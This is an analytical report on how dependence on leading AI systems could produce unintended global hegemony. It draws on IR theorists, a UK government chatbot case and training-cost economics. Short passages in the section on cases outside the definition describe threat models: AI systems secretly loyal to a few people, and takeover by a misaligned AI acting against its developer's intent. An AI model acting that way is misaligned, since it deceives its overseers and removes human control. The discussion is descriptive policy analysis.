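# AI hegemony without a hegemon's plan: how AI could reorder global power when no one intends it

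## What AI hegemony means and what makes it unintended

AI hegemony is lasting dominance in world politics that rests on artificial intelligence. Other countries depend on the leading AI systems, follow the terms that the systems' owners and home governments set, and come to treat those terms as normal. Writers on international relations usually picture a hegemon as a state that knows it leads and works to keep its place. With AI, companies, ministries and ordinary users could create a comparable dominance without intending to, through many separate decisions made for smaller purposes.

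A chatbot on the British government's website shows how the dependence comes about. In July 2023 the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, made a prototype that answered questions from the site's own guidance. Its engineers used open-source tools for working with large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. After two years of trials, the prototype had become an application on Amazon's cloud that used an Amazon model to search the guidance and models from the American company Anthropic to write the answers. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team judged each change by six criteria, including factual accuracy, relevance and reputational safety. None of the six concerned who controls the model or where it runs. When the pilot began, Hersey (2025) noted the oddity that a chatbot running from Ireland, entirely on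 US technology, had come out of a deal with Anthropic that was part of Britain's efforts at AI sovereignty.

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the service became available in May 2026 to everyone with the app, which had 563,000 registered users. People have to opt in, and few had. *Conversational AI is coming to government* (Gold, 2026) put the total since March at about 7,800 users and 15,000 questions. The British state can test the chatbot from outside, and the government's AI Security Institute has deliberately attacked it to find weak points. Examining how it works inside is harder. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* lists the lack of transparency about how such models store and process data among the main problems of AI in public services.

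On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both for every customer. It did so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a public service using an older one would have kept running, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after Washington lifted the controls. But public authorities in Europe had already begun to use the two models, according to Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock*, citing the Danish broadcaster TV 2. The AI Security Institute also lost access and could no longer test them, according to Hindustan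 Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*.

### Hegemony and structural power

Hegemony means lasting dominance in which others depend on the leader, follow its rules and largely accept them. This acceptance distinguishes hegemony from coercion alone. An occupying army, for example, dominates a country without being a hegemon there. The emphasis on consent goes back to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci.

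The political economist Susan Strange made familiar the distinction between structural power, the power to shape the conditions under which others choose, and the power to order them about. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows Max Weber in using the everyday notion of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. An actor can have structural power without facing resistance or favouring any outcome. A cloud company has it over a hospital if the company's prices determine which software the hospital can afford, even if nobody at the company has ever thought about hospitals.

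AI hegemony is hegemony that rests on control of, or dependence on, leading AI systems. A chatbot with fewer than eight thousand users is at most a fragment of that, and the Government Digital Service says it will keep evaluating new models, so it may change supplier. The chatbot still deserves attention because language models are also used elsewhere in British government and politics. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) found them being used for officials' emails, ministers' briefings and speeches in the House of Commons. It also reports that text from one has entered an act of parliament, and that the officials who knew chose not to publicise this. Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, so the extent of this use is hard to check. By September 2026 the founder of GOV.UK was warning that Britain risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a few foreign firms (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns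 Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*).

Cultural theorists and design researchers use similar terms ("algorithmic hegemony", "AIgemony", sometimes "AI hegemony" itself) for something else, the way AI shapes what people find plausible. Bahrami (2025), a design researcher, coined "AIgemony" for the influence that arises when people and AI systems act on each other and that helps some people spread "dominant narratives". Bahrami's example is the American Dream, a story that makes an unequal order look natural. The paper combines Gramsci's view that a ruling class is behind such stories with the French philosopher Michel Foucault's view that the power behind them belongs to no class. It adds that AI systems can adjust a message to each listener and so shift beliefs in ways no ruling group chose. Dominant groups are still the main drivers in this account, but their hold is unstable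 because the same tools help others attack the prevailing story.

Lyu, in *Artificial Intelligence Hegemony*, goes further and describes a hegemony that works by automated patterning, without will or intent in the machine. Models tend to reproduce what is frequent in their training data, platforms spread the output, and certain ways of reasoning become the default. Lyu's most convincing example is the Mandarin word *yǐnsī*, which is usually translated as "privacy" but can carry a sense of shame or improper concealment. A scholar who starts from an AI system's English equivalent may miss the very difference worth studying. The political examples are weaker evidence for hegemony without intent, since the people who circulated AI-generated images for the French far right during the 2024 election certainly acted with intent, even though the software had none. Lyu also calls the process undetectable,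 which would make it hard to confirm.

This report uses "hegemony" in its political sense, to mean dominance among states, and between states and the companies they rely on. The cultural sense is still relevant to one part of the definition, because people who get their information through a foreign model may come to accept its maker's terms more readily.

### The layers of AI production

Depending on AI means depending on several layers of technology and the companies that supply them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, describes AI as a layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, Hindustan Times reports. The chips are specialised processors, housed by the thousand in data centres. Cloud companies rent out their processing capacity, known as compute. Developers use compute to train models, and the most capable models at any time are called frontier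 models. Applications use models for particular tasks. GOV.UK Chat, for example, is a British application that uses Anthropic's models and Amazon's cloud.

A country can be strong in one layer and vulnerable in another. A chokepoint is a position that others cannot quickly bypass, and Cognizant's *The UK's AI Sovereignty Problem Goes Deeper Than Which Model You Buy* (2026) argues that chokepoints mostly form at the boundaries between layers. Cognizant is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, but it gives an example from its own work. Its researchers tried to deploy GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, without tying themselves to any one infrastructure. They met noticeably higher costs and delays outside Google's systems, so having access to the model did not free them from dependence on the layer beneath it.

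Ukraine has tried to make its dependence on foreign AI less risky. Its digital ministry holds that a state may use foreign AI technology but should run it on servers the state controls, according to 24 Канал's *Як Україна готується до відключення ШІ в оборонці*. The ministry's public assistant, Diia.AI, uses Google's Gemma, an open-weight model, which means that Google publishes the trained parameters so others can run the model on their own machines. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy already on a Ukrainian server, but it could still withhold the next version or the chips. The ministry is also developing a national language model, which suggests that it does not consider the problem solved.

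### Accident, misuse and structure

Research on AI risk has a vocabulary for outcomes that neither a culprit nor a malfunction explains. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risks into misuse and accident. In misuse, a person uses the technology for a bad purpose, such as making a forged video. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not want, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their counterexample is the European railway network of 1914, which worked as its builders intended, but whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on a war that many of the participants saw as defensive.

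A third category, structural risk, comes from how a technology changes incentives and environments. The test is whether the danger would fall if one agent behaved differently. It would if the forger were stopped or the engineer were more careful, but a structural risk would stay about the same because the situation pushes others towards the same act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. One of their examples bears directly on hegemony. If AI brings increasing returns, so that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, markets may drift towards monopoly without any accident or obvious misuse.

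*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a stricter test. It calls a harm structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (its fit with its developers' intentions) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because addressing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

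By this test, Britain's exposure is largely structural, because if the Government Digital Service had picked OpenAI or Google, Britain would still have relied on an American company for the same service. The loss of Fable 5 in June was not structural, because without one government's order, access would have continued.

The result also depends on the size of the agent whose decision one varies. A different decision by a single ministry would change little, while one by the US government, or by the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, would change a great deal. Structure is therefore a matter of degree. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) similarly conclude that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, and that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". Their example is a fatal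 crash of an Uber test car in 2018. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Competitive incentives contributed to the crash, and incompetence may have too.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks by where the causal chain starts.

- *Antecedent structural causes* are conditions that exist before the AI system and shape its use, such as commercial rivalry that pushes a developer to release a model before testing it properly.
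- *Antecedent AI system causes* start with the technology. Better tracking of submarines and missile launchers, for instance, could undermine nuclear deterrence even if no AI system ever fires a weapon.
- *Deleterious feedback loops* join the two, so that each round strengthens the next. Companies race, governments spend more on AI so as not to fall behind, and the spending speeds up the race.

Kilian's feedback loops come closest to a mechanism for unintended hegemony. In Kilian's account, urgency limits a government's choice to the leading products. This strengthens the firms that make them and makes the government more dependent on a small group of suppliers. Kilian admits that the classification has a chicken-and-egg problem, since every interaction sets off others. It is also conceptual, so it suggests where to look for a loop but does not show that one exists.

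### Three grades of intention

People may aim at an outcome, foresee it as a side effect and accept it, or fail to foresee it, and "unintended" can describe either of the last two. A reader's comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's essay lists the law's finer distinctions: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident. Oblique intent and recklessness fall under "foreseen and accepted". Negligence and accident fall under "not foreseen", but most people would judge them very differently, so failing to foresee an outcome does not by itself clear anyone of blame. Another commenter doubted that the Uber engineers belonged under "not foreseen", since they could hardly have missed that a car without its emergency brake was less safe.

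Governments that buy foreign AI are spread across the two lower grades. Dunn asked in almost every interview whether wholesale adoption gives power to models from the US and China, and even the most optimistic advocates of AI agreed that this was a reasonable argument. Governments kept adopting AI anyway, so they seem to have foreseen this effect and accepted it. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, claimed less foresight after the June order: "We have rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves." The British government commissioned an urgent estimate of what losing access to new American models would cost, but only after the order, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays the Financial Times. Hersey's report on the American chatbot had appeared eight months before the order, so the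 dependence itself could hardly have surprised British ministers, though the size of the possible loss may have.

AI hegemony is unintended, as the term is used here, if no actor aimed at the dominance, even if some foresaw it. The actors can still be pursuing their own advantage. Amazon wants cloud customers, Anthropic wants to sell its models, and the Danish government, short of staff and facing long case queues, expects AI to free at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035, Dagens reports. Suppose that two AI companies each set out to beat the other, and that after some years every ministry in Europe has to rent from one of the two. Neither the companies nor the ministries, which chose the better product each time, intended that dependence. To show that someone did intend the dominance, one would have to find an actor who aimed at that overall pattern. Evidence that the participants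 were greedy or competitive would not be enough.

### Two cases outside the boundary

A small group that uses AI to seize power may achieve dominance, but that dominance is planned. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes three routes: developers who take control through their own systems, military coups, and political leaders who use AI to make themselves irremovable. In the first, the AI systems a company spreads through the economy and the army might be secretly loyal to a few people. None of these power grabs would happen without someone intending them, so they count as misuse under the counterfactual test.

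Extreme power concentration is a wider category that includes both planned and unplanned outcomes. Stead and Hobbs define it as a situation in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in an entrenched way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The routes they list include hacking, seizure by force, and a lead that one country or laboratory gains gradually and that then reinforces itself. This last route can produce AI hegemony without a plan. Hegemony need not be as harmful as extreme power concentration, because countries can depend on a leader, follow its rules and still live well.

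Takeover by a misaligned AI, one that acts in ways it knows its developer did not intend, falls outside the definition for a different reason. Humans would not have intended it, but the dominant party would be the AI system itself, and the remedy would be aligning that system. The hardest case to classify is one that Clarke and Whittlestone take from earlier writing on AI safety, in which competent and well-meaning people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because those who refuse cannot keep up economically or militarily. The same pressures could produce AI hegemony, but in this case the AI systems end up in control, and no country or company leads.

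## Theories of hegemony and what they require of the dominant power

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a hegemon has to want its position. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that a country leads only if it accepts the job, while Susan Strange argued that a country can dominate others even when its officials think mainly about problems at home. Four other classical accounts lie between these two. These theories mostly describe Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, each of which stood well ahead of other states. AI has two rival centres, the United States and China, and private companies hold much of the capacity, so none of the theories fits it without adjustment.

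### Gramsci and Cox: leadership by consent

Antonio Gramsci developed his idea of hegemony in the notebooks he kept as a prisoner of Italy's Fascist government between 1929 and 1935. He wanted to explain why revolution had succeeded in Russia in 1917 but failed in Western Europe. He argued that the ruling class in the West governed through schools, churches, newspapers and associations as well as through the police, and that most people came to regard its leadership as natural. It held force in reserve for those who did not consent. To keep the consent of the groups it led, it had to make real concessions to them, although it would not give up its control of the economy. Hegemony ends in what Gramsci called a "crisis of authority", when people stop believing in their rulers and only coercion keeps those rulers in place.

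In this account, a ruling class pursues its own interests and relies on intellectuals and political parties to organise consent. It does not need a master plan, because teachers and journalists can spread its outlook just by doing their jobs.

The Canadian political scientist Robert Cox extended the idea to world politics in two essays of 1981 and 1983. He distinguished three interacting forces: ideas, institutions, and material capabilities such as industry and weapons. A world order is hegemonic when the three fit together so well that the leading state's rules appear to serve everyone's interest, so being the strongest state is not enough. Cox counted Britain as a hegemon only from about 1845 to 1875 and the United States from 1945 to 1965. Between those periods, there were powerful states but none whose leadership the others broadly accepted.

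International organisations help sustain such an order by writing down its rules, making them respectable and recruiting officials from poorer countries. The order weakens when groups inside several countries build coalitions around a different idea of how the economy should work. Cox's hegemony begins with a class that dominates at home and then expands abroad. Somebody therefore intends the expansion, though not necessarily the world order that results.

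Private ownership of AI fits fairly easily into Gramsci and Cox's theory, because the leading group in it is a class whose companies work across borders. The theory also requires consent, which is harder to find. Denmark's digitalisation minister called her country's reliance on foreign platforms naive, and few users of the GOV.UK app have switched on its chatbot. People may use a foreign model because it is the best available, without believing that its maker should lead.

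Both governments offer reasons for accepting their lead. The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt compared these reasons in an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. According to Infobae, Washington presents its technology as a "trusted" space, in contrast to the "coercive dependencies" of the Chinese system, while Beijing presents its open-source models as a global public good. Cox would probably have called this a non-hegemonic order, or two smaller hegemonies side by side.

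Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt write about empires rather than hegemony. Prothom Alo's *এআই সাম্রাজ্য*, a Bengali text that closely follows their essay, defines an empire as a system of rule over large populations without their direct consent. An AI empire in this sense could exist without an AI hegemony.

### Kindleberger: a leader that pays for public goods

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger argued that the slump that began in 1929 went so deep and lasted so long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that other countries could not sell elsewhere, lend abroad when private lenders had stopped, and supply cash to banks in a panic. Such stability is a public good, meaning that countries benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Every government is tempted to let others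 provide it, so one large economy has to contribute more than its share.

Kindleberger preferred the word "leadership" to "hegemony", and his theory requires more intention from the dominant power than any of the others. The arrangement lasts only while the leader is able and willing to supply public goods. In the 1930s the United States had the resources to lead, but its unwillingness alone left the world without a leader. Duncan Snidal objected in 1985 that a few large states could supply such goods together. He added that a dominant state might force smaller ones to pay for them, in which case the payments would resemble a tax.

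It is unclear what the equivalent public goods in AI would be. Access to a frontier model is more like club membership than a public good, because the provider can shut people out, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after the US government's order. According to *Войната за AI могъщество*, on the Bulgarian site Actualno, Washington offers its partners models, chips and infrastructure, and expects them to respect its export restrictions and rely less on China. Open-weight models come closer to a public good, but only in the versions already published.

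Safety testing and early warning of dangerous capabilities would be public goods in the full sense. The June order made them harder to supply in one respect, because Britain's AI Security Institute could no longer test the two models. A defender of the order could reply that keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them also protects everyone. Whether the United States was leading or refusing to lead then depends on how real the danger was and whether losing access made foreigners any safer.

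### Gilpin: dominance that becomes too expensive

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains dominance in terms of costs and benefits. A state expands as long as it expects to gain more than it spends. If it becomes dominant, it can set the rules for trade and territory, and other states obey it without a fight because of its prestige. But it also has to pay for armies, allies and administration, while its technology and methods spread to its rivals. In time the cost of keeping its position rises faster than its income. Gilpin thought that war had usually resolved the mismatch between a declining state's position and its real strength.

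In Gilpin's theory, the dominant state weighs costs and benefits and wants the gains that dominance brings, although nobody intends its decline. AI fits this theory badly in one respect, because no one in the process of building data centres weighs the costs and benefits for the United States as a whole. American companies decide how many to build by comparing their own costs with expected revenue, and the government may end up defending supply lines and customers that it never decided to acquire.

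Gilpin divided a country's income between protection, consumption and investment, and argued that in an ageing great power, protection and consumption tend to squeeze investment. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt have updated this argument as an "imperial trilemma". According to *Войната за AI могъщество*, they claim that a great power that tries to defend its global position, keep its technological lead and give its own people a high standard of welfare may be unable to sustain all three.

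This claim is weaker than what economists usually mean by a trilemma. In their standard example, a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent interest-rate policy, because any two of them rule out the third. No comparable constraint prevents a country whose income grows fast enough from combining a technological lead, global commitments and generous welfare. The claim is a forecast about a country's finances, so it needs financial evidence.

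Some of that evidence supports it. In 2024 the United States paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt and spent about $874 billion on defence, according to Infobae. The gap was under one per cent, so the trend matters more than exactly when interest overtook defence spending. If nothing changes, interest payments will be twice the defence budget by about 2036. The federal deficit of $2 trillion also reflects the rising cost of Social Security, the public pension system, and Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people. The historical parallel is Britain, which won two world wars and then had to sell imperial assets to pay its debts.

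These figures show that welfare and military commitments compete for the same budget, but not that AI competes for it too, because the federal government pays for little of the American lead in AI. It put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. The periods differ and the federal figure excludes military spending, but the private figure is more than thirty times larger, which leaves a wide margin for error. The large American technology companies committed over $600 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it borrowed on public and private credit markets.

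The pressure on the American lead is therefore mostly indirect. Heavy government borrowing could raise interest rates for companies, or investors could lose confidence before AI earns enough. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that only financial and physical constraints now hold back the AI races between companies and between superpowers. The physical constraints include electricity, and residents of states such as Texas and Utah have begun to oppose new data centres. The dollar temporarily eases the financial constraint because foreigners' savings help pay for American expansion.

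China fits the trilemma more closely because its government pays for more of the technology itself. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports a preliminary plan to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, funded mostly by long-term government bonds. That is about $59 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the American companies' figure for 2026, although the American figure includes all of the companies' capital spending and the Chinese plan is a single programme. Chinese local governments already have trillions of dollars in off-budget debt for infrastructure and property.

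Two further points weaken the trilemma as a general rule. The goals partly support each other, because the American lead relies on chips from Taiwan, and the United States could lose that lead if it gave up its commitments there. AI might also raise productivity and tax revenue enough to pay for the other goals. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt allow for this, but warn that investing in AI would deepen the financial trouble if the gains came late. The trilemma is therefore a plausible account of what could wear down either power, but it does not establish that a great power must give up one of the three goals.

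### Keohane: rules that outlast the leader

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) begins by defining a hegemon in material terms, as a state that controls raw materials, capital and markets and has an advantage in making highly valued goods. In an earlier book, Keohane and Joseph Nye had written that a hegemon must also be willing to maintain the rules between states. *After Hegemony* argues that many of these rules survive when the hegemon weakens, because governments find them useful. Common rules make agreements easier to reach and make it clearer which states are keeping them. States also find it easier to keep an old institution than to build a new one.

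The leader's will therefore matters most when the rules are created. Other countries may later go on following rules that have outlived their original purpose, and those rules can preserve the leader's old advantages without anyone deciding to keep them. This makes Keohane's theory useful for thinking about unintended hegemony, but AI has few rules of the kind he studied. When a foreign ministry uses an American model, the main rules it faces are the company's terms of service, which the company can rewrite, and US export controls, which Washington can change without other countries' agreement.

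The country with the best models does not always write the rules. In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford distinguishes an American approach to digital regulation that relies on markets, a Chinese one that serves the state, and a European one that protects individual rights. The European Union is far behind in frontier models, yet companies that want European customers have to follow its law.

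### Strange: four structures

Susan Strange developed her theory in the 1980s against colleagues who believed that American power was in decline. They pointed out that the United States was doing less to keep the world economy stable. Strange replied that it was unwilling to do more, which is different from being unable. In *States and Markets*, her book of 1988, she located structural power in four areas:

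- security, or who protects whom and on what terms
- production, or who makes what, and how
- finance, or who can create credit
- knowledge, or who discovers and stores it, and who gets access to it

This kind of dominance lasts as long as others have to work within the structures, and it ends when they gain control of those structures or build their own. Strange later argued that much of this authority was passing from states to markets and companies. Of the six theories, hers depends least on a willing leader and most easily accounts for powerful private firms.

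In AI, the two centres, the United States and China, lead in different structures. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt put the United States about six months ahead in advanced chatbots and software tools, and China ahead in robotics and industrial automation. China has plentiful electricity and a near-monopoly of rare earths, but cannot manufacture the latest chips. The United States dominates in chips and frontier models, but lacks minerals and has an overstretched electricity grid. A country elsewhere might rely on both American models and Chinese robots, and it could not work out which of the two was its hegemon by adding up the four structures.

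### Guzzini: three meanings of structural power

Other scholars used Strange's term "structural power" to mean different things. Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, distinguished three meanings. He was criticizing neorealism, which explains world politics much as economists explain markets, treating states as rational actors that respond to constraints. Neorealists regard power as their central concept, but Guzzini argued that their economic method had narrowed it by leaving out effects that nobody intends.

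*Indirect institutional power* is the ability to change the rules of the game rather than win under the existing ones. The political scientist Stephen Krasner called it "meta-power" and gave the example of developing countries trying to change the institutions in which they dealt with richer ones. This kind of power is intentional, and neorealists can accommodate it because they already hold that power depends on the setting. David Baldwin, another political scientist, illustrated this dependence with a robber who demands "your money or your life" and has little power over someone about to commit suicide. Similarly, when President Truman told Stalin about the atomic bomb in 1945, Stalin pretended not to care, which made the bomb less useful for bargaining. An actor can therefore gain power either by getting more of what others value or by changing the situation so that what it already has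 becomes more valuable. For example, a government changes the situation when it persuades its allies to restrict exports of chip-making machines.

*Non-intentional power* is the ability to affect others without meaning to. Guzzini illustrates it with an image from the French scholar Pierre Hassner, in which the grass suffers equally whether the elephants above it are fighting or making love. His example is the European currency crisis of September 1992. German reunification had caused inflation, which the government's tax and spending policies only partly contained, so the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, raised interest rates. This helped set off speculation against the British pound and the Italian lira, which were linked to the German mark. So much money crossed borders that central banks soon found it too expensive to defend the exchange rates. The Bundesbank was dealing with a German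 problem, but because its currency mattered across Europe, other countries had to make part of the painful adjustment.

An AI company would have the same kind of effect if it withdrew an old model that few of its American customers still used, forcing a dozen foreign tax offices to rebuild their software.

Neorealists leave out unintended effects because they analyse how one actor intentionally changes another's behaviour. Guzzini draws here on the political scientist William Riker, who distinguished between cause as a recipe, meaning what someone could do to produce a result, and cause as everything that explains the result. On the recipe view, an unintended effect is part of the environment or bad luck. Guzzini objects that this treats the side effects of powerful actors' decisions as a kind of fate, whereas Strange wanted to show that those actors could have made a difference if they had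 chosen to.

To account for these effects, Guzzini draws on the philosopher Peter Morriss, who treats power as a capacity. Morriss says people have "non-epistemic" power when they can produce an effect without knowing it or without being able to control it. This kind of power matters to anyone trying to work out what others might do to them. A government that depends on a foreign model, for example, needs to consider how the supplier could affect it, even if the supplier means well.

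*Impersonal power* does not come from any particular actor. In one version, markets and institutions favour certain positions, whoever occupies them. Investors, for instance, can play governments off against each other because capital crosses borders more easily than governments do. In another, the power lies in what everyone takes for granted. Richard Ashley, a critic of neorealism, took this idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bourdieu used the word *doxa* for beliefs so obvious that nobody argues about them, which lose their power once someone has to defend them.

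The British chatbot team's criteria, which left out who controls the model, could illustrate either agenda-setting or doxa. If someone considered that question and excluded it, that was agenda-setting. If it never occurred to anyone, officials probably already regarded foreign control as normal. Since the June order, European ministers have had to discuss foreign control openly, so at least some of them no longer take it for granted.

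Guzzini does not want to call all of this power, because a concept that covers every effect of human action would explain nothing. It would also be a mistake to infer that those who benefit from an arrangement have power, since a free rider benefits but remains vulnerable to changes in the arrangement. A country with cheap access to excellent foreign models is in that position. But those who treat social structures only as constraints find "structural power" a contradiction in terms, and miss how structures also enable people to act.

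He solves this by separating "power", the capacity of an agent to produce effects, intended or not, from "governance", the effects of shared practices and routines that no single agent produces. The analyst has to examine both together. The Bundesbank exercised power through its decisions, but they had such large effects because the European monetary system gave the German mark its special position.

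The distinction also affects blame. Guzzini argues that the capacity to bring about an outcome is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, which has to be judged case by case. He considers it misplaced to blame individuals for governance, although human actions sustain it and could change it. Guzzini is clarifying concepts and does not try to measure how much of anyone's power is unintended. Still, his argument removes one objection to the idea of unintended hegemony, namely that power requires intention.

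### Barnett and Duvall: four types of power

Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, classify power by whether it works through interactions between existing actors or makes them the kind of actors they are. They also classify it by whether the connection between the actors is direct or diffuse.

*Compulsory power* is direct control by one actor over another. Many definitions of it require intention, but Barnett and Duvall's does not. They point out that civilians killed by a bomb by mistake have certainly experienced the power of those who dropped it. The June 2026 order had a milder side effect of this kind. Washington aimed it at foreign nationals, but Anthropic's American customers lost the two models too.

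*Institutional power* works indirectly, through rules and organisations that no single actor owns. It can outlive the people who created the rules and have effects they never expected. For instance, if a group of allies agreed on common safety standards for AI, a country that joined ten years later might find that only two companies could meet them.

*Structural power*, in Barnett and Duvall's narrower sense, creates positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as master and slave. People in the weaker position may come to accept it as their proper place. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe a global division of labour in AI that could work this way. Minerals come from Congo and Indonesia, and workers in Kenya and the Philippines label data for a few dollars an hour. The centre turns these inputs into finished systems and sells them back at a higher price. Ferguson, Klaassen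 and Schmidt leave open whether people in those countries accept the arrangement.

*Productive power* works through the categories people think in. Calling some states "democratic" and others "rogue" changes what governments feel entitled to do to them. "Trusted" AI may become such a category if ministries begin to treat a country's choice of supplier as a sign of which camp it belongs to.

Barnett and Duvall also criticise Guzzini, mistakenly, for reserving the word "power" for intended effects. His definition covers whatever an agent has the capacity to bring about. He does differ from them on effects that no agent produces, which he calls governance and they count as power. Calling an outcome power naturally leads one to ask who gains and who loses from it, while calling it governance leads one to ask first which routines produce it. Both questions matter for understanding the growth of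 dependence on AI.

### A four-part test

The six theories of hegemony differ most in what they ask of the leader's will.

| Theory | What hegemony consists of | What sustains it | What ends it | Does it need a willing leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramsci | One class leads with the consent of others | Concessions, everyday institutions, force in reserve | Loss of consent | A class that organises consent, but no master plan |
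| Cox | Material capabilities, ideas and institutions that fit together | International organisations and shared ideas | Rival coalitions | For expansion, not for the whole order |
| Kindleberger | Supply of public goods | Ability and willingness to pay | Loss of either | Yes |
| Gilpin | The strongest state sets the rules | Benefits greater than costs | Costs that outgrow income, often followed by war | Yes, though nobody wills the decline |
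| Keohane | Superior resources, which support common rules | The usefulness of the rules | Loss of resources, though rules may survive | Mainly at the founding |
| Strange | Power over security, production, finance and knowledge | Others have to work within these structures | Others gain control or build their own | No |

Together, these theories suggest four conditions for AI hegemony: a material lead, dependence, rule-setting and acceptance. Supplying public goods may be one reason others accept a country's lead, but it is not a separate condition, because a country can dominate without providing any.

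A *material lead* means being ahead in frontier AI models and in what they require, including chips, energy, capital and skilled people. Access to someone else's model does not count. In their opinion piece *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg make the same distinction when they define sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced systems. A company's lead counts towards its home country's only as far as the government can direct the company. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compare OpenAI and Anthropic to the East India companies, which bargained with rulers but operated under their own states' authority. The AI companies negotiate with presidents but need official permission to build a data centre.

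A country's *dependence* on a supplier is how much it would lose if the supplier disappeared and how long it would take to find another. A ministry that uses a supplier heavily but could switch within a week depends very little on that supplier, though it may still depend on the supplier's country. Governments can use such dependence to pressure other countries, which political scientists call weaponized interdependence, but the dependence exists before anyone uses it.

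*Rule-setting* means that others follow terms the leader wrote, whether in treaties, export controls, technical standards or company contracts. The terms should apply beyond a single transaction, and ignoring them should put others at a disadvantage. European regulation shows that this condition can be met without a material lead.

*Acceptance* is the hardest condition to observe, because silence may mean approval, resignation or the lack of an alternative. The best evidence comes from governments that have a choice. If a government stays with the leader when a comparable system is available at a similar price, and defends that choice after a disruption, it probably accepts the leader's position. A government that stays only because leaving would cost too much is dependent on the leader.

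A country that meets only the first two conditions can coerce others but is not yet a hegemon. Since there are two centres, each might meet all four conditions in one part of the world and fail in another. The conditions do not include the leader's intention, so one can establish that a hegemony exists before asking whether anyone planned it. Hegemony also has to last. The shortest hegemony Cox identifies lasted twenty years, so a six-month lead in chatbots matters only if American companies can renew it with each generation of models.

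## Why the production of frontier AI concentrates

One explanation of how the leading AI companies could keep their lead is a feedback loop. Training a frontier model costs a great deal before anyone has paid to use it. A company that can afford the training gets a better model, which brings in users and revenue. The revenue pays for more compute and more skilled people, who build the next model. The loop can continue without any company wanting dominance, as long as each spends what it earns on keeping up with the others.

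Three kinds of increasing returns could favour whichever AI developer is ahead. Economies of scale lower the cost per user as the number of users grows. Network effects make a product more useful to each user as others adopt it. Learning by doing makes a producer better as it produces more. The evidence for these effects in AI is uneven.

### Training costs and economies of scale

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

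Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but it can be roughly estimated. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed and a chip rents for $2 an hour, training Grok 4 took about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million. Different assumptions could easily halve or double this estimate, which excludes salaries, failed experiments and the computing used to answer users. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing for all purposes in 2025, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

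The training cost stays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. A cost of $700 million comes to $100 per subscriber with 7 million subscribers, and $10 with 70 million. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models therefore tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. In a 2025 follow-up in *Economic Policy*, they found fierce competition among the leaders as well, but warned that economies of scale could still bring more concentration.

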